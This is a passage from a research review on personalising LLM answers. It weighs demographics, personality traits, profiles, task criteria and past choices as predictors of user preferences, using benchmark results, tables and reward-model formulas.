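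With the 8B model, P-GenRM scored 65.32%, against 63.27% for Zhang and colleagues' own version of this baseline. The two-point gain cannot all be attributed to user information, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before scoring and had more elaborate training. A fairer comparison would train the same reward model three times, once with no user information, once with demographics and once with past choices.

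*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* comes closer to this, although its models are much simpler than an LLM. They predict ratings from which LLM wrote an answer and from measurable features of the answer, such as its length and use of lists. The study used PRISM without Ryan and colleagues' filters and tested the models on held-out conversations from 1,307 participants. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows the effect of adding information about the user, or of improving the shared model instead.

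| Change to the shared model | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with LLMs | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add feature weights learned from the user's other conversations | −0.02 | – |
| Add the user's liking for particular LLMs, from other conversations | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Use a more flexible shared model, with no user information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

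Past choices again predicted preferences better than demographics, but only because using demographics made the predictions worse. Neither kind of past-choice information clearly improved the ranking of answers, though the personal feature weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings.

People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights are normally distributed, about nine in ten people prefer the longer answer when all else is equal, so knowing a person's exact weight will seldom change which answer a model ranks first. This preference for length may be specific to PRISM, where the LLMs were instructed to stay under 50 words.

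The weights were also very hard to estimate for any one person. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their record, the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.02. A simulation in which people's weights really differed by the estimated amount produced correlations almost as low, so such short records would be expected to give a near-zero correlation even when the differences are real. More conversations per person might make past choices much more useful.

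### What users thought of the answers

All these tests use existing answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The second was trained on the pooled PRISM choices. The third was trained on the same choices and also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own choices. The fourth was a Llama model without this training, but with information about the participant in its prompt.

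For some participants, that information was a list of demographic attributes. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their past choices, their conversations and their own account of what they wanted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 52 for the demographic prompts and 59 for the fuller profiles. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between prompting conditions minimal and mostly pool the conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-point gap and standard errors below one.

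The model with personal codes averaged 65, nearly six points above the unmodified model. Most of that gain came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general, since the model trained on pooled choices scored only 1.46 points lower. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between these two was not statistically significant.

The demographic prompts did poorly partly because they led to shorter answers. The prompted models' first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 355 for the two trained ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick an answer by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly worse than the unmodified one in participants' choices and rankings, while the model with personal codes kept an advantage.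 The Llama models used for prompting were also well behind the best models of 2026, which might make better use of the same profile.

### How much do demographics explain?

The weak results for demographics fit a larger body of research on how people rate texts. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, collected datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness. They used a regression to split the variance in the ratings into three parts: one due to the raters' recorded characteristics, one due to the text, and a remainder. The share due to the characteristics is

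R²_m = V_characteristics / (V_characteristics + V_text + V_remainder)

In most datasets, the regression explained less than 10% of the variance. A similar regression explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, but it also used data on their attitudes and behaviour.

These percentages slightly understate the importance of the rater for personalisation. V_text includes judgements that most people share, such as finding a string of insults ruder than a thank-you note. A personalised model has to explain why two people disagree about the same text, so the share is more relevant with V_text removed from the denominator. It can be calculated from Hu and Collier's published figures.

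| Judgement | Known about the raters | Share of all variance (%) | Share after removing the text's effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 106,035 comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| Social acceptability, mostly US raters | Demographics | 9.7 | 14.6 |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Social bias | Demographics | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| Offensiveness | Demographics | 2.9 | 4.1 |
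| Politeness | Demographics | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Social acceptability, 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Even by this measure, demographics leave at least 85% of the disagreement unexplained. The regression treats each characteristic separately, so it could miss an effect that appears only among, say, older women. The researchers also measured its fit on the same data they used to build it, so its predictions for new people would probably be worse.

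A small share of variance can still help to predict choices. Suppose that a user's true differences in reward between pairs of answers follow a bell curve centred on zero, and so do the predictions. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance, the share of pairs they get right is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π

An R² of 1% gives 53% accuracy, 5% gives 57%, and 15% gives 63%. The demographic judges scored 53–55% on PRISM, which is about what we would expect if demographics explained 1–2% of the variation in people's taste in chatbot answers. Some of that accuracy came from the answers themselves, not the demographics.

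LLMs don't necessarily use all the information in raters' characteristics. These characteristics explained 9% of the variance in the irony ratings, but when Hu and Collier added them to the prompts of six LLMs, including GPT-4, the models' predictions explained only one percentage point more of the variance on average.

Later work mostly supports this. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on why raters disagree, reports that the effect of demographics depends on the task. Demographics do not consistently explain differences in judgements of sentiment or word similarity, and moral values influence judgements of offensiveness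 more than geography or culture does.

A large difference between groups can still explain little of the variation in people's labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater. But 92% of the variance in the labels came from differences between tweets, which leaves at most 8% for demographics and everything else about the raters. Presumably, most tweets were clear enough that both groups gave them the same label, and the groups differed mainly on borderline ones.

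None of these studies measured preferences between chatbot answers. Demographics probably matter more when people rate insults and sexism, which often concern the rater's own group, than when they judge how long an explanation of heat pumps should be.

### Attributes that work as a name tag

Some studies find that demographics improve predictions. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen without a model learning anything about demographic groups. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the US had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an arbitrary rater ID.

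When the test used new texts but raters already seen in training, attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. The ID numbers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID numbers brought no substantial further gain. An ID number contains no information about a person, so it could help only by linking the rater to their scores on other texts. Those scores are behavioural evidence, stored in the model's weights instead of the prompt.

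The benefit of attributes almost disappeared when the test used raters who were not in the training data. If the model had learned how women in their forties tend to rate politeness, for example, it should have been able to apply this to a new rater in that group.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contradiction by comparing two kinds of rater. Gains were largest for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. If Ines, the hypothetical engineer, were the only Portuguese civil engineer of 34 in a dataset, those facts would identify her as reliably as her name, and a model could use them to look up her past ratings without learning anything that applied to other Portuguese engineers.

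*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports a more favourable result for demographics, finding that they contribute substantially to explaining differences between raters when a model uses rich combinations of attributes instead of one at a time. Combinations might well matter, since being young may mean something different in Lagos than in Lisbon. But the richer the combination, the fewer people share it, and the more easily a model can use it to identify individual raters. Testing the model on people whose ratings it has never seen is the best way to tell whether it is learning from demographics or recognising individuals.

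### Why AlignX gives the opposite order

On AlignX, the dataset of artificial users built from Reddit replies, descriptions scored 91% and behaviour 58–60%, but on PRISM the larger judges did better with past choices than with demographics. The two results don't conflict, because the datasets use very different kinds of description. An LLM wrote each AlignX description to fit one pair of replies, knowing which reply counted as correct. PRISM participants filled in a survey about their age, education and religion before they saw any answers.

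Past choices and personas gave 51–58% accuracy in Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, not far below the AlignX figures, although the accuracy measures differ. The larger gap is in the scores for descriptions, which are 91% on AlignX and about 54% on PRISM. By the formula above, an input would have to explain about 92% of the variance in a user's preferences to reach 91% accuracy. Demographics explain far less than that in all of Hu and Collier's datasets.

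PRISM users are real and AlignX users are not, but that is only part of the difference. Balepur and colleagues' personas also revealed the preferred answer, on pairs from ordinary preference datasets. An LLM that knew which answer a PRISM participant had picked could probably write an equally effective description of that person.

We can't tell from the description "34, Portugal, civil engineer" whether Ines will pick the short heat-pump answer or the page of thermodynamics, because an engineer might want either. "A busy engineer with no patience for theory" is enough to predict her choice, but the useful part, "no patience for theory", is not demographic.

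## Which descriptions of a user are worth having?

Descriptions of a user differ mainly in how much a system still has to guess when it uses them to judge an answer. Ines's occupation leaves it to guess nearly everything about what she wants from the answer, while a request to "compare the running costs in January with those of my gas boiler" leaves very little to guess. The table orders five kinds of description from the most guesswork to the least.

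| Kind of description | In Ines's case | What the system still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic group | "34, Portugal, civil engineer" | What such people like, and whether she is typical of them |
| Personality trait | "Highly conscientious" | How the trait affects her taste in answers |
| General profile | "Renovating an old flat, cycles to work, careful with money" | Which of these facts matter for this question |
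| Stated preference about answers | "Brief answers, with sources" | How brief, and whether she wants that here |
| Requirements for the task | "Compare the January costs with my gas boiler's" | Very little |

The more directly a description indicates which answer a user wants, the fewer questions it applies to. Ines's occupation is available for every question she asks, but the request about her boiler helps with only one.

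No single study tests the whole order, and most of the evidence comes from artificial users. The differences can be tiny with real people. In Zhang and colleagues' preliminary experiment on PRISM, descriptions of the users' own requirements for an answer scored less than a point higher than demographics.

### Group labels and stereotypes

When the only information available about a user is their group, the best guess about them is whatever is typical of that group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured how much LLMs rely on such guesses. For 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, they had seven LLMs answer 55 of the survey's questions. The LLMs were given either no information about the participant, a profile of six demographic attributes, or a conversation between a simulated version of the participant and a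 chatbot.

The researchers measured fit as the correlation between an LLM's answers and the participant's. They also counted how often the LLM's answers were closer than the participant's to the group's median answers. Another real member's answers are closer about 50% of the time.

| Model | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, conversation | Closer to the group, profile (%) | Closer to the group, conversation (%) |
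|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539–0.574 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.595–0.603 | 83.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527–0.552 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.577–0.593 | 69.4 | 46.7 |

Profiles improved the fit for five of the seven models, but they also pulled most people's predicted answers towards the middle of their group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping. That conclusion is fair, but a forecaster who knew only the six attributes and always gave the group's median answer would score 100% on this measure of stereotyping. Much of the stereotyping is therefore due to the six attributes, which don't show how a person differs from the group.

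The conversations reduced stereotyping in all seven models, but this did not necessarily bring the answers closer to the individual. GPT-5.1's answers fitted participants slightly worse with a conversation than with no information. The conversations were about careers and investments, which may reveal little about someone's values. In another test, with 80 real PRISM conversations, the answers of three of four models moved significantly away from the group average, but the test did not measure whether they moved towards the user.

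LLMs also exaggerate what a label can predict. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On questions about US attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. In the US data, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the answers the models gave on their behalf. Stronger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, Llama-3.1-8B.

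An LLM's stereotypes about demographic groups are sometimes wrong about which group favours a position more. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports 110 comparisons in which a survey found a difference between two groups. LLM personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 cases, reversed it in 51 and tied in ten.

How a system learns a user's group also matters. Tonneau (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that different cues to the same group, such as a name, changed LLMs' responses in only partly overlapping ways. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that explicit demographic information improved speech models' personalisation when the user had asked for it, but increased stereotyped behaviour when the user had not.

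Group labels still have uses. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs given relevant attributes predicted survey answers better on questions that divided people than on questions where most people agreed. Without attributes, the pattern was reversed. Which attributes help also depends on the task. *MetaPersona* (2026) points out that ideology shapes how people vote, whereas a habit of reflective thinking predicts who falls for misinformation. Ines's occupation might help a system judge how much thermodynamics she can follow, but probably not whether she wants a joke.

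### Personality as a guide to relevant preferences

A personality trait at least describes the person and not just the group. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used traits to work out which of a user's known preferences matter for a new question. Suppose someone who dislikes small talk and finds parties draining asks for ideas for Saturday. A search by topic might lead an assistant to recommend a rooftop mixer they once mentioned, while a search by personality would find the preferences that suggest a quieter day.

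The researchers used the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They generated 1,200 artificial preferences, each with a question and four possible recommendations, and spread them evenly over the high and low ends of each trait. An LLM had to pick the right recommendation using preferences from other topics. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

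| Preferences in the prompt | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.75 | 50.5 | 38 |
| Five, from a mixture of traits | 29.25 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| Five that share the trait behind the question | 63.00 | 97.5 | 99.25 |
| The same five, plus two unrelated ones | 61.75 | 95 | 98 |

Preferences that shared the right trait helped a lot, and a little noise did little harm. But Zhao and colleagues built each question around a trait, so the right recommendation nearly always expressed it, whereas real preferences don't follow so neatly from personality. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 97.75% when it saw only trait labels for the preferences and recommendations, which is close to matching "low extraversion" with "low extraversion".

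PrefEval, an earlier benchmark of artificial preferences, is a fairer test because it was not designed around traits. Accuracy on it was 46.25% without preferences, 67.50% with mixed preferences and 82.50% with preferences that shared the right trait. The 15-point gain over mixed preferences is still large, but it is less than half the gain on the new dataset.

A deployed system would also have to work out the traits for itself. Gemma-3-4B was only 30.25% accurate when given preferences found by an ordinary search tool. Training the tool to retrieve preferences with the same trait raised accuracy to 43%, still 20 points below the model's accuracy when given the correct preferences. A longer history did not make up for a lack of relevance, since Gemini-2.5-Pro did slightly worse with 25 mixed preferences than with five.

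Gemma was also right only 0–40% of the time when inferring low levels of a trait from users' preferences, though it recognised high levels. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its training made it avoid unflattering judgements. If so, a user who likes routine may get recommendations suited to someone adventurous.

The evidence about real people comes from 15 annotators, who judged questions that matched their own dominant trait and approved of the intended recommendation 91% of the time. The study did not report whether people with the opposite trait would have rejected it.

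### When a profile is too vague

A general profile contains more facts, but only some of them will matter for a given question. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could use such a profile when given one. They created 200 artificial users from a handful of real profiles, with details such as occupation, diet, travel habits and favourite tools. Nine human evaluators read a user's profile and chose the answer that best suited the user. The LLM then had to match their choices in 8,298 test cases, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

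Easy cases compared the chosen answer with one that was generic or did not fit the user. Medium and hard cases compared two answers personalised to slightly different degrees, and were classed as hard when the evaluators agreed less. "Specific" questions came from an LLM that had inferred features of the user, while "general" ones came from an existing dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

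| Model | Specific: easy | Specific: medium | Specific: hard | General: easy | General: medium | General: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.6 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 70.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.4 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

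One hard case concerns staying healthy with a busy schedule. The evaluators preferred an answer about the user's 5:30 workouts, Apple Watch and cold-brew coffee to one that suggested a morning run, stretching in spare moments and a portable heart-rate monitor. Either would suit a busy person who likes gadgets, so it is hard to tell from the profile which is better. The evaluators agreed only moderately on such cases, so an accuracy of about 70% may be close to the best possible.

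The easy cases may be a poor test of a profile's value, because many can be solved without one. The evaluators chose the answer that Tao and colleagues' reward model rated as wordier in 84% of the easy specific cases and 61% of the hard ones. Training also helped mostly with the easy cases. After learning from pairs that included 10,000 answers written with a profile and their counterparts without one, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct improved from 49.8% to 85.9% on easy specific questions, but only from 50.5% to 57.1% on hard ones.

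Tao and colleagues also compared the profile with memories, which were posts, reviews and similar texts that an LLM had judged interesting to the user. The profile beat retrieved memories across all the tasks, and the memories were usually no better than having no information about the user. In one example, a user from north-east China asked what to eat to recover after skiing. The system retrieved a memory about a fat-loss diet but missed where the user lived, which mattered because of the climate and the local food.

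This comparison favours the profile, because an LLM wrote the personalised answers from it and the evaluators judged them against it. The memories were also weak behavioural evidence, because they recorded what the user might like to read rather than which answers the user had chosen. The result shows that scattered memories are hard to use, but it does not show that an explicit profile of a real person would predict their choices better than their past choices do.

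Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from user studies in *GRAVITY*. They trained an LLM on artificial comparison pairs built from profiles of interests, values, beliefs and personality, and had it write book descriptions for 400 Amazon users. People preferred its output more than 86% of the time. Because the profiles combined several kinds of information, this figure can't show which of them helped.

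### When a description is out of date

Even a specific, accurate profile can lose its value as the user changes. *WASP* (2026) measured how well a language model predicted a person's new texts after reading some of their earlier ones, using one dataset of reviews and one of abstracts. The measure was loss, which is lower when the prediction is better.

| Text the model read first | Loss, one dataset | Loss, the other dataset |
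|---|---|---|
| The user's most recent texts | 2.4512 | 1.9931 |
| The user's oldest texts | 2.4967 | 2.0536 |
| Another user's texts | 2.5390 | 2.0584 |

A user's recent texts were more useful than a stranger's. The user's oldest texts kept about half of that advantage in one dataset and only 7% in the other. People may have moved on to new subjects without changing their tastes, but a profile based on their old texts would still have become less useful.

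*PersonaMem-v3* followed 1,554 of its users' sustained interests and found that 77% grew stronger with repeated activity, while 13% faded. An assistant can go wrong when it cannot tell lasting interests from faded ones. In failed cases, it often built its answer around an expired interest, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise.

Deleting old entries only partly solves the problem. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on artificial users whose lives changed over 15 months. None could both keep the facts that stayed true and replace those that changed, because the mechanism that protected stable facts tended to block updates. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) notes that deployed systems tend to keep what they have stored. If Ines finishes her renovation without mentioning it, the entry "renovating an old flat" could shape the answers she gets for years.

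### Criteria for the question at hand

Requirements for the current question avoid most of these problems, and *Personalized RewardBench* shows how much they can help under ideal conditions. Ma, Gao and colleagues built this benchmark from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the asker's history and about five criteria for a good answer, based on that person's stated needs. For a question about a problem at work, one criterion was communication with the user's supervisor.

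For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria, which counts as the preferred answer, and another to avoid them. Human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.84–4.93 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the rejected ones 1.44–1.49. Both scored well for general quality.

The better reward models reached about 70–75% accuracy without being given the user or the criteria, which is better than guessing. Gemini-3-Flash had the best result, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Ma and colleagues explain this by an overlap between personal criteria and ordinary good advice. Most people with a problem at work would benefit from talking to their supervisor, so a model can score that answer higher without any information about the user.

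The answers also differed slightly in helpfulness and style. Annotators rated the preferred answers at 4.89–4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones at 4.30–4.55. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the", picked the preferred answer 61–65% of the time. Ma and colleagues cite the classifiers' limited accuracy as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, along with the finding that rewording the answers changed reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points. But 65% is well above chance, so style may account for part of the accuracy reward models reached without a profile.

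When Gemini-3-Flash received the criteria along with the user's history, its accuracy rose to 97.78% on arts and entertainment, 98.60% on society and culture, and 99.09% on lifestyle. These figures are a ceiling, because the same criteria had determined which answer was correct. They show that the pairs are consistent and that a strong LLM can check an answer against a list. No user chose between the two answers, so the figures do not measure how often real users would choose the one labelled as preferred.

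The user's history was much less helpful than the criteria. When Ma and colleagues gave general reward models ten of the user's past questions with the accompanying explanations, the models were less accurate than with no profile. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the no-profile level, when a separate model first used the history to predict the criteria for the new question. Reward models trained with user information did not benefit consistently from profiles either. Profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, but results with Llama-3.2-3B were mixed.

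### Asking the user

The obvious way to get the criteria is to ask the user. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models that could ask a simulated user up to five questions before solving a problem. The problems came from ten existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. Each user had weighted preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain. An LLM scored how well the explanation met each preference, and the weighted sum of those scores gave its overall fit.

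The same user may want different things for different tasks. In the researchers' example, Alice wants technical terms when she is studying for a medical exam and plain language when she is the patient in an emergency. A standing preference such as "use technical terms" would fail her in the emergency, so it ranks below the requirements of the task.

Li, Bose and colleagues measured the effect of the questions by comparing three answers from the same model: a generic one, one written after asking the questions, and one written with all the preferences supplied.

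gain = 100 × (fit after asking − generic fit) / (fit with all preferences − generic fit)

If a generic answer scores 3.0, an answer with full information 4.0 and an answer after asking 2.8, the gain is −20. Gains were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), meaning that the average answer after asking fit the user worse than a generic one. Each combination averages many conversations, so the share of users who got a worse answer may differ from 29.0%. The lowest gain was −50.4, for o3 on logic problems. The highest was 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, where asking achieved about 40% of the improvement that full information would have allowed.

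The models asked only about 1.4 to 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to fit the user better (correlation 0.445). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more improved the fit on social reasoning and reduced it on mathematics and science. Asking about analogies doesn't help a model answer a user who mainly wants reassurance, and the model may then change parts of its answer that were fine.

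Personalisation also made the solutions less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems when they gave generic answers, 61.8% when they were given all the preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Having to ask cannot explain the drop to 61.8%, because the models already had the preferences. Some may have struggled to solve a problem while also, for example, avoiding advanced methods for a beginner.

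The simulated users knew what they wanted and could answer any question about it. Real people often cannot explain their needs or say what is wrong with an answer, as Li, Bose and colleagues acknowledge. How well people can do this may depend on the subject, since people's corrections in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments improved predictions for moral dilemmas but not for films. Ines can probably say that she wants running costs, but she may not know that she would like a worked example until she compares an answer that has one with an answer that doesn't.

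## How do systems turn behaviour into a usable preference signal?

Users who cannot explain what they want can still choose between two answers. Systems learn from users' choices and writing in four main ways, which the table lists by what the system keeps about a user after processing their history.

| What the system keeps | How it learns to use behaviour | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The raw history, pasted into the prompt | No training, or fine-tuning of the model that reads it | Any readable account of what the model inferred |
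| A hidden vector | Training on many users' comparison pairs | Interpretability, and transfer to other models |
| A list of named preference directions | An LLM labels the history, and a second model learns to use the labels | Any preference that is not on the list |
| A written description | Selection or training that favours descriptions which predict the user's other choices | Details that the description leaves out |

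### Pasting the history into the prompt

The simplest method is to copy a user's past choices or comments into the prompt before the new question. This preserves every detail of those examples and requires no training, but the LLM often fails to infer the user's preferences from them.

The paper introducing AlignXplore, a 2025 model that infers preferences from choices, tested this on AlignX, the dataset of artificial users. The test gave an LLM judge four of a user's past comparison pairs and had it predict which of two new replies the user would prefer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 50.33% of cases, slightly below its 51.37% with no information about the user. Much larger models did no better with the same pairs, at 49.03% for QwQ-32B and 50.12% for DeepSeek-R1.

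Adding a user's raw history to the prompt can make answers worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on Roleplay, whose simulated users have detailed personas, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writing the answers. GPT-4o, which could see the persona, preferred answers written with the user's history over those written without it only 35% of the time. The history's eight past pairs added about 3,000 tokens to the prompt, few of them relevant.

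Results also depend on the model that reads the history. On ELIX, where users differ in level of education, answers written with the raw history won 79% of comparisons for DeepSeek-R1 but only 27% for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Claude Sonnet 4 won 72% on ELIX but 14% on Roleplay, so a history that reveals little about the user can mislead even a strong model.

Training helps a great deal. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on raw histories, its alignment accuracy rose from 56% to 74% on ELIX and from 51% to 95% on Review, where users differ only in the sentiment and length they want. But the skill may not carry over to other kinds of history. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on raw histories using the existing TALLRec method. The model was 82% accurate at predicting which news stories people would click when it saw their earlier clicks, but its accuracy fell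 to 49.90%, about chance, when the history came from AlignX instead.

Even when the method works, nobody can see what the model has concluded about the user. If Ines gets an answer full of thermodynamics, she has no profile to correct and could only delete parts of her history and try again.

### A hidden vector for each user

Instead of rereading the history for every question, a system can convert it once into a short list of numbers. Many personalised reward models of this kind use the formula

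r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ holds K shared scores and w_u the user's weights on them. Nobody has to name the scores. Training finds whichever K scores best predict the choices of many users together, so one of them may mix formality with length, or have no obvious meaning.

The methods differ mainly in how they find a user's vector. LoRe and PReF adjust w_u step by step until it fits the user's own comparison pairs. Both are "low-rank" reward models, meaning they use a few shared scores instead of a separate model for each user. PAL learns a small set of prototypes, or typical patterns of preference, and treats each person as a mixture of them. Ines might be 70% one prototype and 30% another.

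Variational preference learning (VPL) trains an encoder, a network that maps a user's labelled pairs to a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model then takes a vector from that distribution as an extra input, in place of the weighted sum above. Adding a new user takes little compute because the encoder needs only one pass over their pairs. When pairs are scarce, however, the encoder may produce nearly the same distribution for everyone, in which case the reward model learns to ignore it. VPL scored 51.20% accuracy on AlignX in tests by AlignXplore's developers.

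Lee and colleagues try to fix this in Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which tracks how uncertain it is about each user. For every comparison pair i, its encoder outputs an estimate μ_i of where the user lies in a space of preferences, and a variance σ_i² that is larger when the pair is less informative. VRF combines the estimates by giving more weight to the more certain ones:

μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

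σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

Suppose the space has one dimension. One choice gives an estimate of 1 with a variance of 0.25, and another gives an estimate of 0 with a variance of 1. The combined estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.2, which is lower than either original variance even though the two estimates differ. Under this formula, the variance always falls as choices are added, so it can indicate that a user has contradictory tastes only if the encoder assigns high variance to the individual choices.

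VRF then compares the user with K shared types, each of which also has a mean and a spread. The closer a type is to the user, the more weight its score gets in w_u. New users who have made few choices therefore start from patterns VRF has learned from other people.

The last step moves predictions closer to 50% when the shared scores conflict. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two scores, and one is 3 points higher for answer a while the other is 1 point higher for answer b. The average difference is 1 in favour of a, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a 73% chance that the user prefers a. The variance of the two differences is 4, so VRF first divides the average by √(1 + π × 4/8), or about 1.6, and predicts 65%. During training, the same step reduces the influence of pairs on which a user's scores conflict.

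Lee and colleagues compared these methods using Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for users not in the training data.

| Method | PersonalLLM (artificial users) | TL;DR (summaries) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model, no user information | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

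VRF did best on all three datasets, but the older methods often did worse than a model that knew nothing about the user. On PRISM, whose users are real people, VRF beat that model by only 1.4 points, and each figure varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between training runs. The PersonalLLM column uses the most diverse version of that dataset, yet a single shared model was right 90.5% of the time, so even those users mostly agree.

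VRF's predicted probabilities on PRISM were also closer to how often people made each choice, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. Lee and colleagues did not test a shared model with similarly softened predictions, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from knowing the user.

A hidden vector is fast to use, but a company that replaces its reward model must recompute every user's vector. Ines also could not read her vector or spot a mistake in it.

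The vector methods above also need comparison pairs. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by using the internal state of the LLM that writes the answers. The user's vector is the LLM's final hidden state after it has read the user's history or profile, and the question and each candidate answer get similar vectors. A small network (1 to 30 million parameters) scores each candidate from these three vectors. The network is trained on texts that users wrote, with higher target scores for candidates that share more wording with the user's own text.

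On all nine datasets that Ma and colleagues tried, this network chose candidates closer to the user's own writing than four general reward models with seven or eight billion parameters did. However, a user's own writing may differ from what they like to read.

### Named preference directions

Designers can avoid unreadable vectors by defining in advance what each number means. Guan and colleagues divide this approach into three steps: choose a set of qualities, estimate the user's preference on each quality from individual examples, and combine the estimates, which may conflict.

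In the preference-bridged model that Li and colleagues trained on AlignX, an LLM labels each comment or comparison pair separately on AlignX's 90 qualities. The system averages the labels and gives the answering model the directions that aren't neutral as a short text. The answering model has learned from many examples to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one when given such a text.

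The preference lists used in training come from AlignX's own labels, but in the test an LLM infers them. The answering model therefore learns from cleaner lists than it later receives, because the inferring LLM adds many preferences that users don't have, as its low precision showed. A longer history helped only a little. The version trained on 7% of AlignX had an alignment accuracy of 57.16% with four comparison pairs, and its best result with 16 examples was 59.31%.

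Ines could read such a list and cross out what is wrong. Other models could also take it as input, but they may not be able to use it well. Li and colleagues' fully trained model scored 82% on the three qualities in P-Soups. When the AlignXplore paper tested the preference-bridged method with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the method scored 51% on expertise, 54% on informativeness and 31% on style. The accuracy measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the method's success depends on a model trained to interpret the lists.

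A fixed list also forces every taste into the nearest category. AlignX has entries for finance and home decor but none for wanting to know what a heat pump costs to run in January. Adding a quality later is possible but hard. Li and colleagues added two, a preference for wit over seriousness and a preference for practical over theoretical answers. After further training on 6,355 examples, the preference-bridged model scored 53.73% on them, compared with 51.82% for a Llama model given the same extra training but not previously trained on AlignX.

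### Guess, check and summarise

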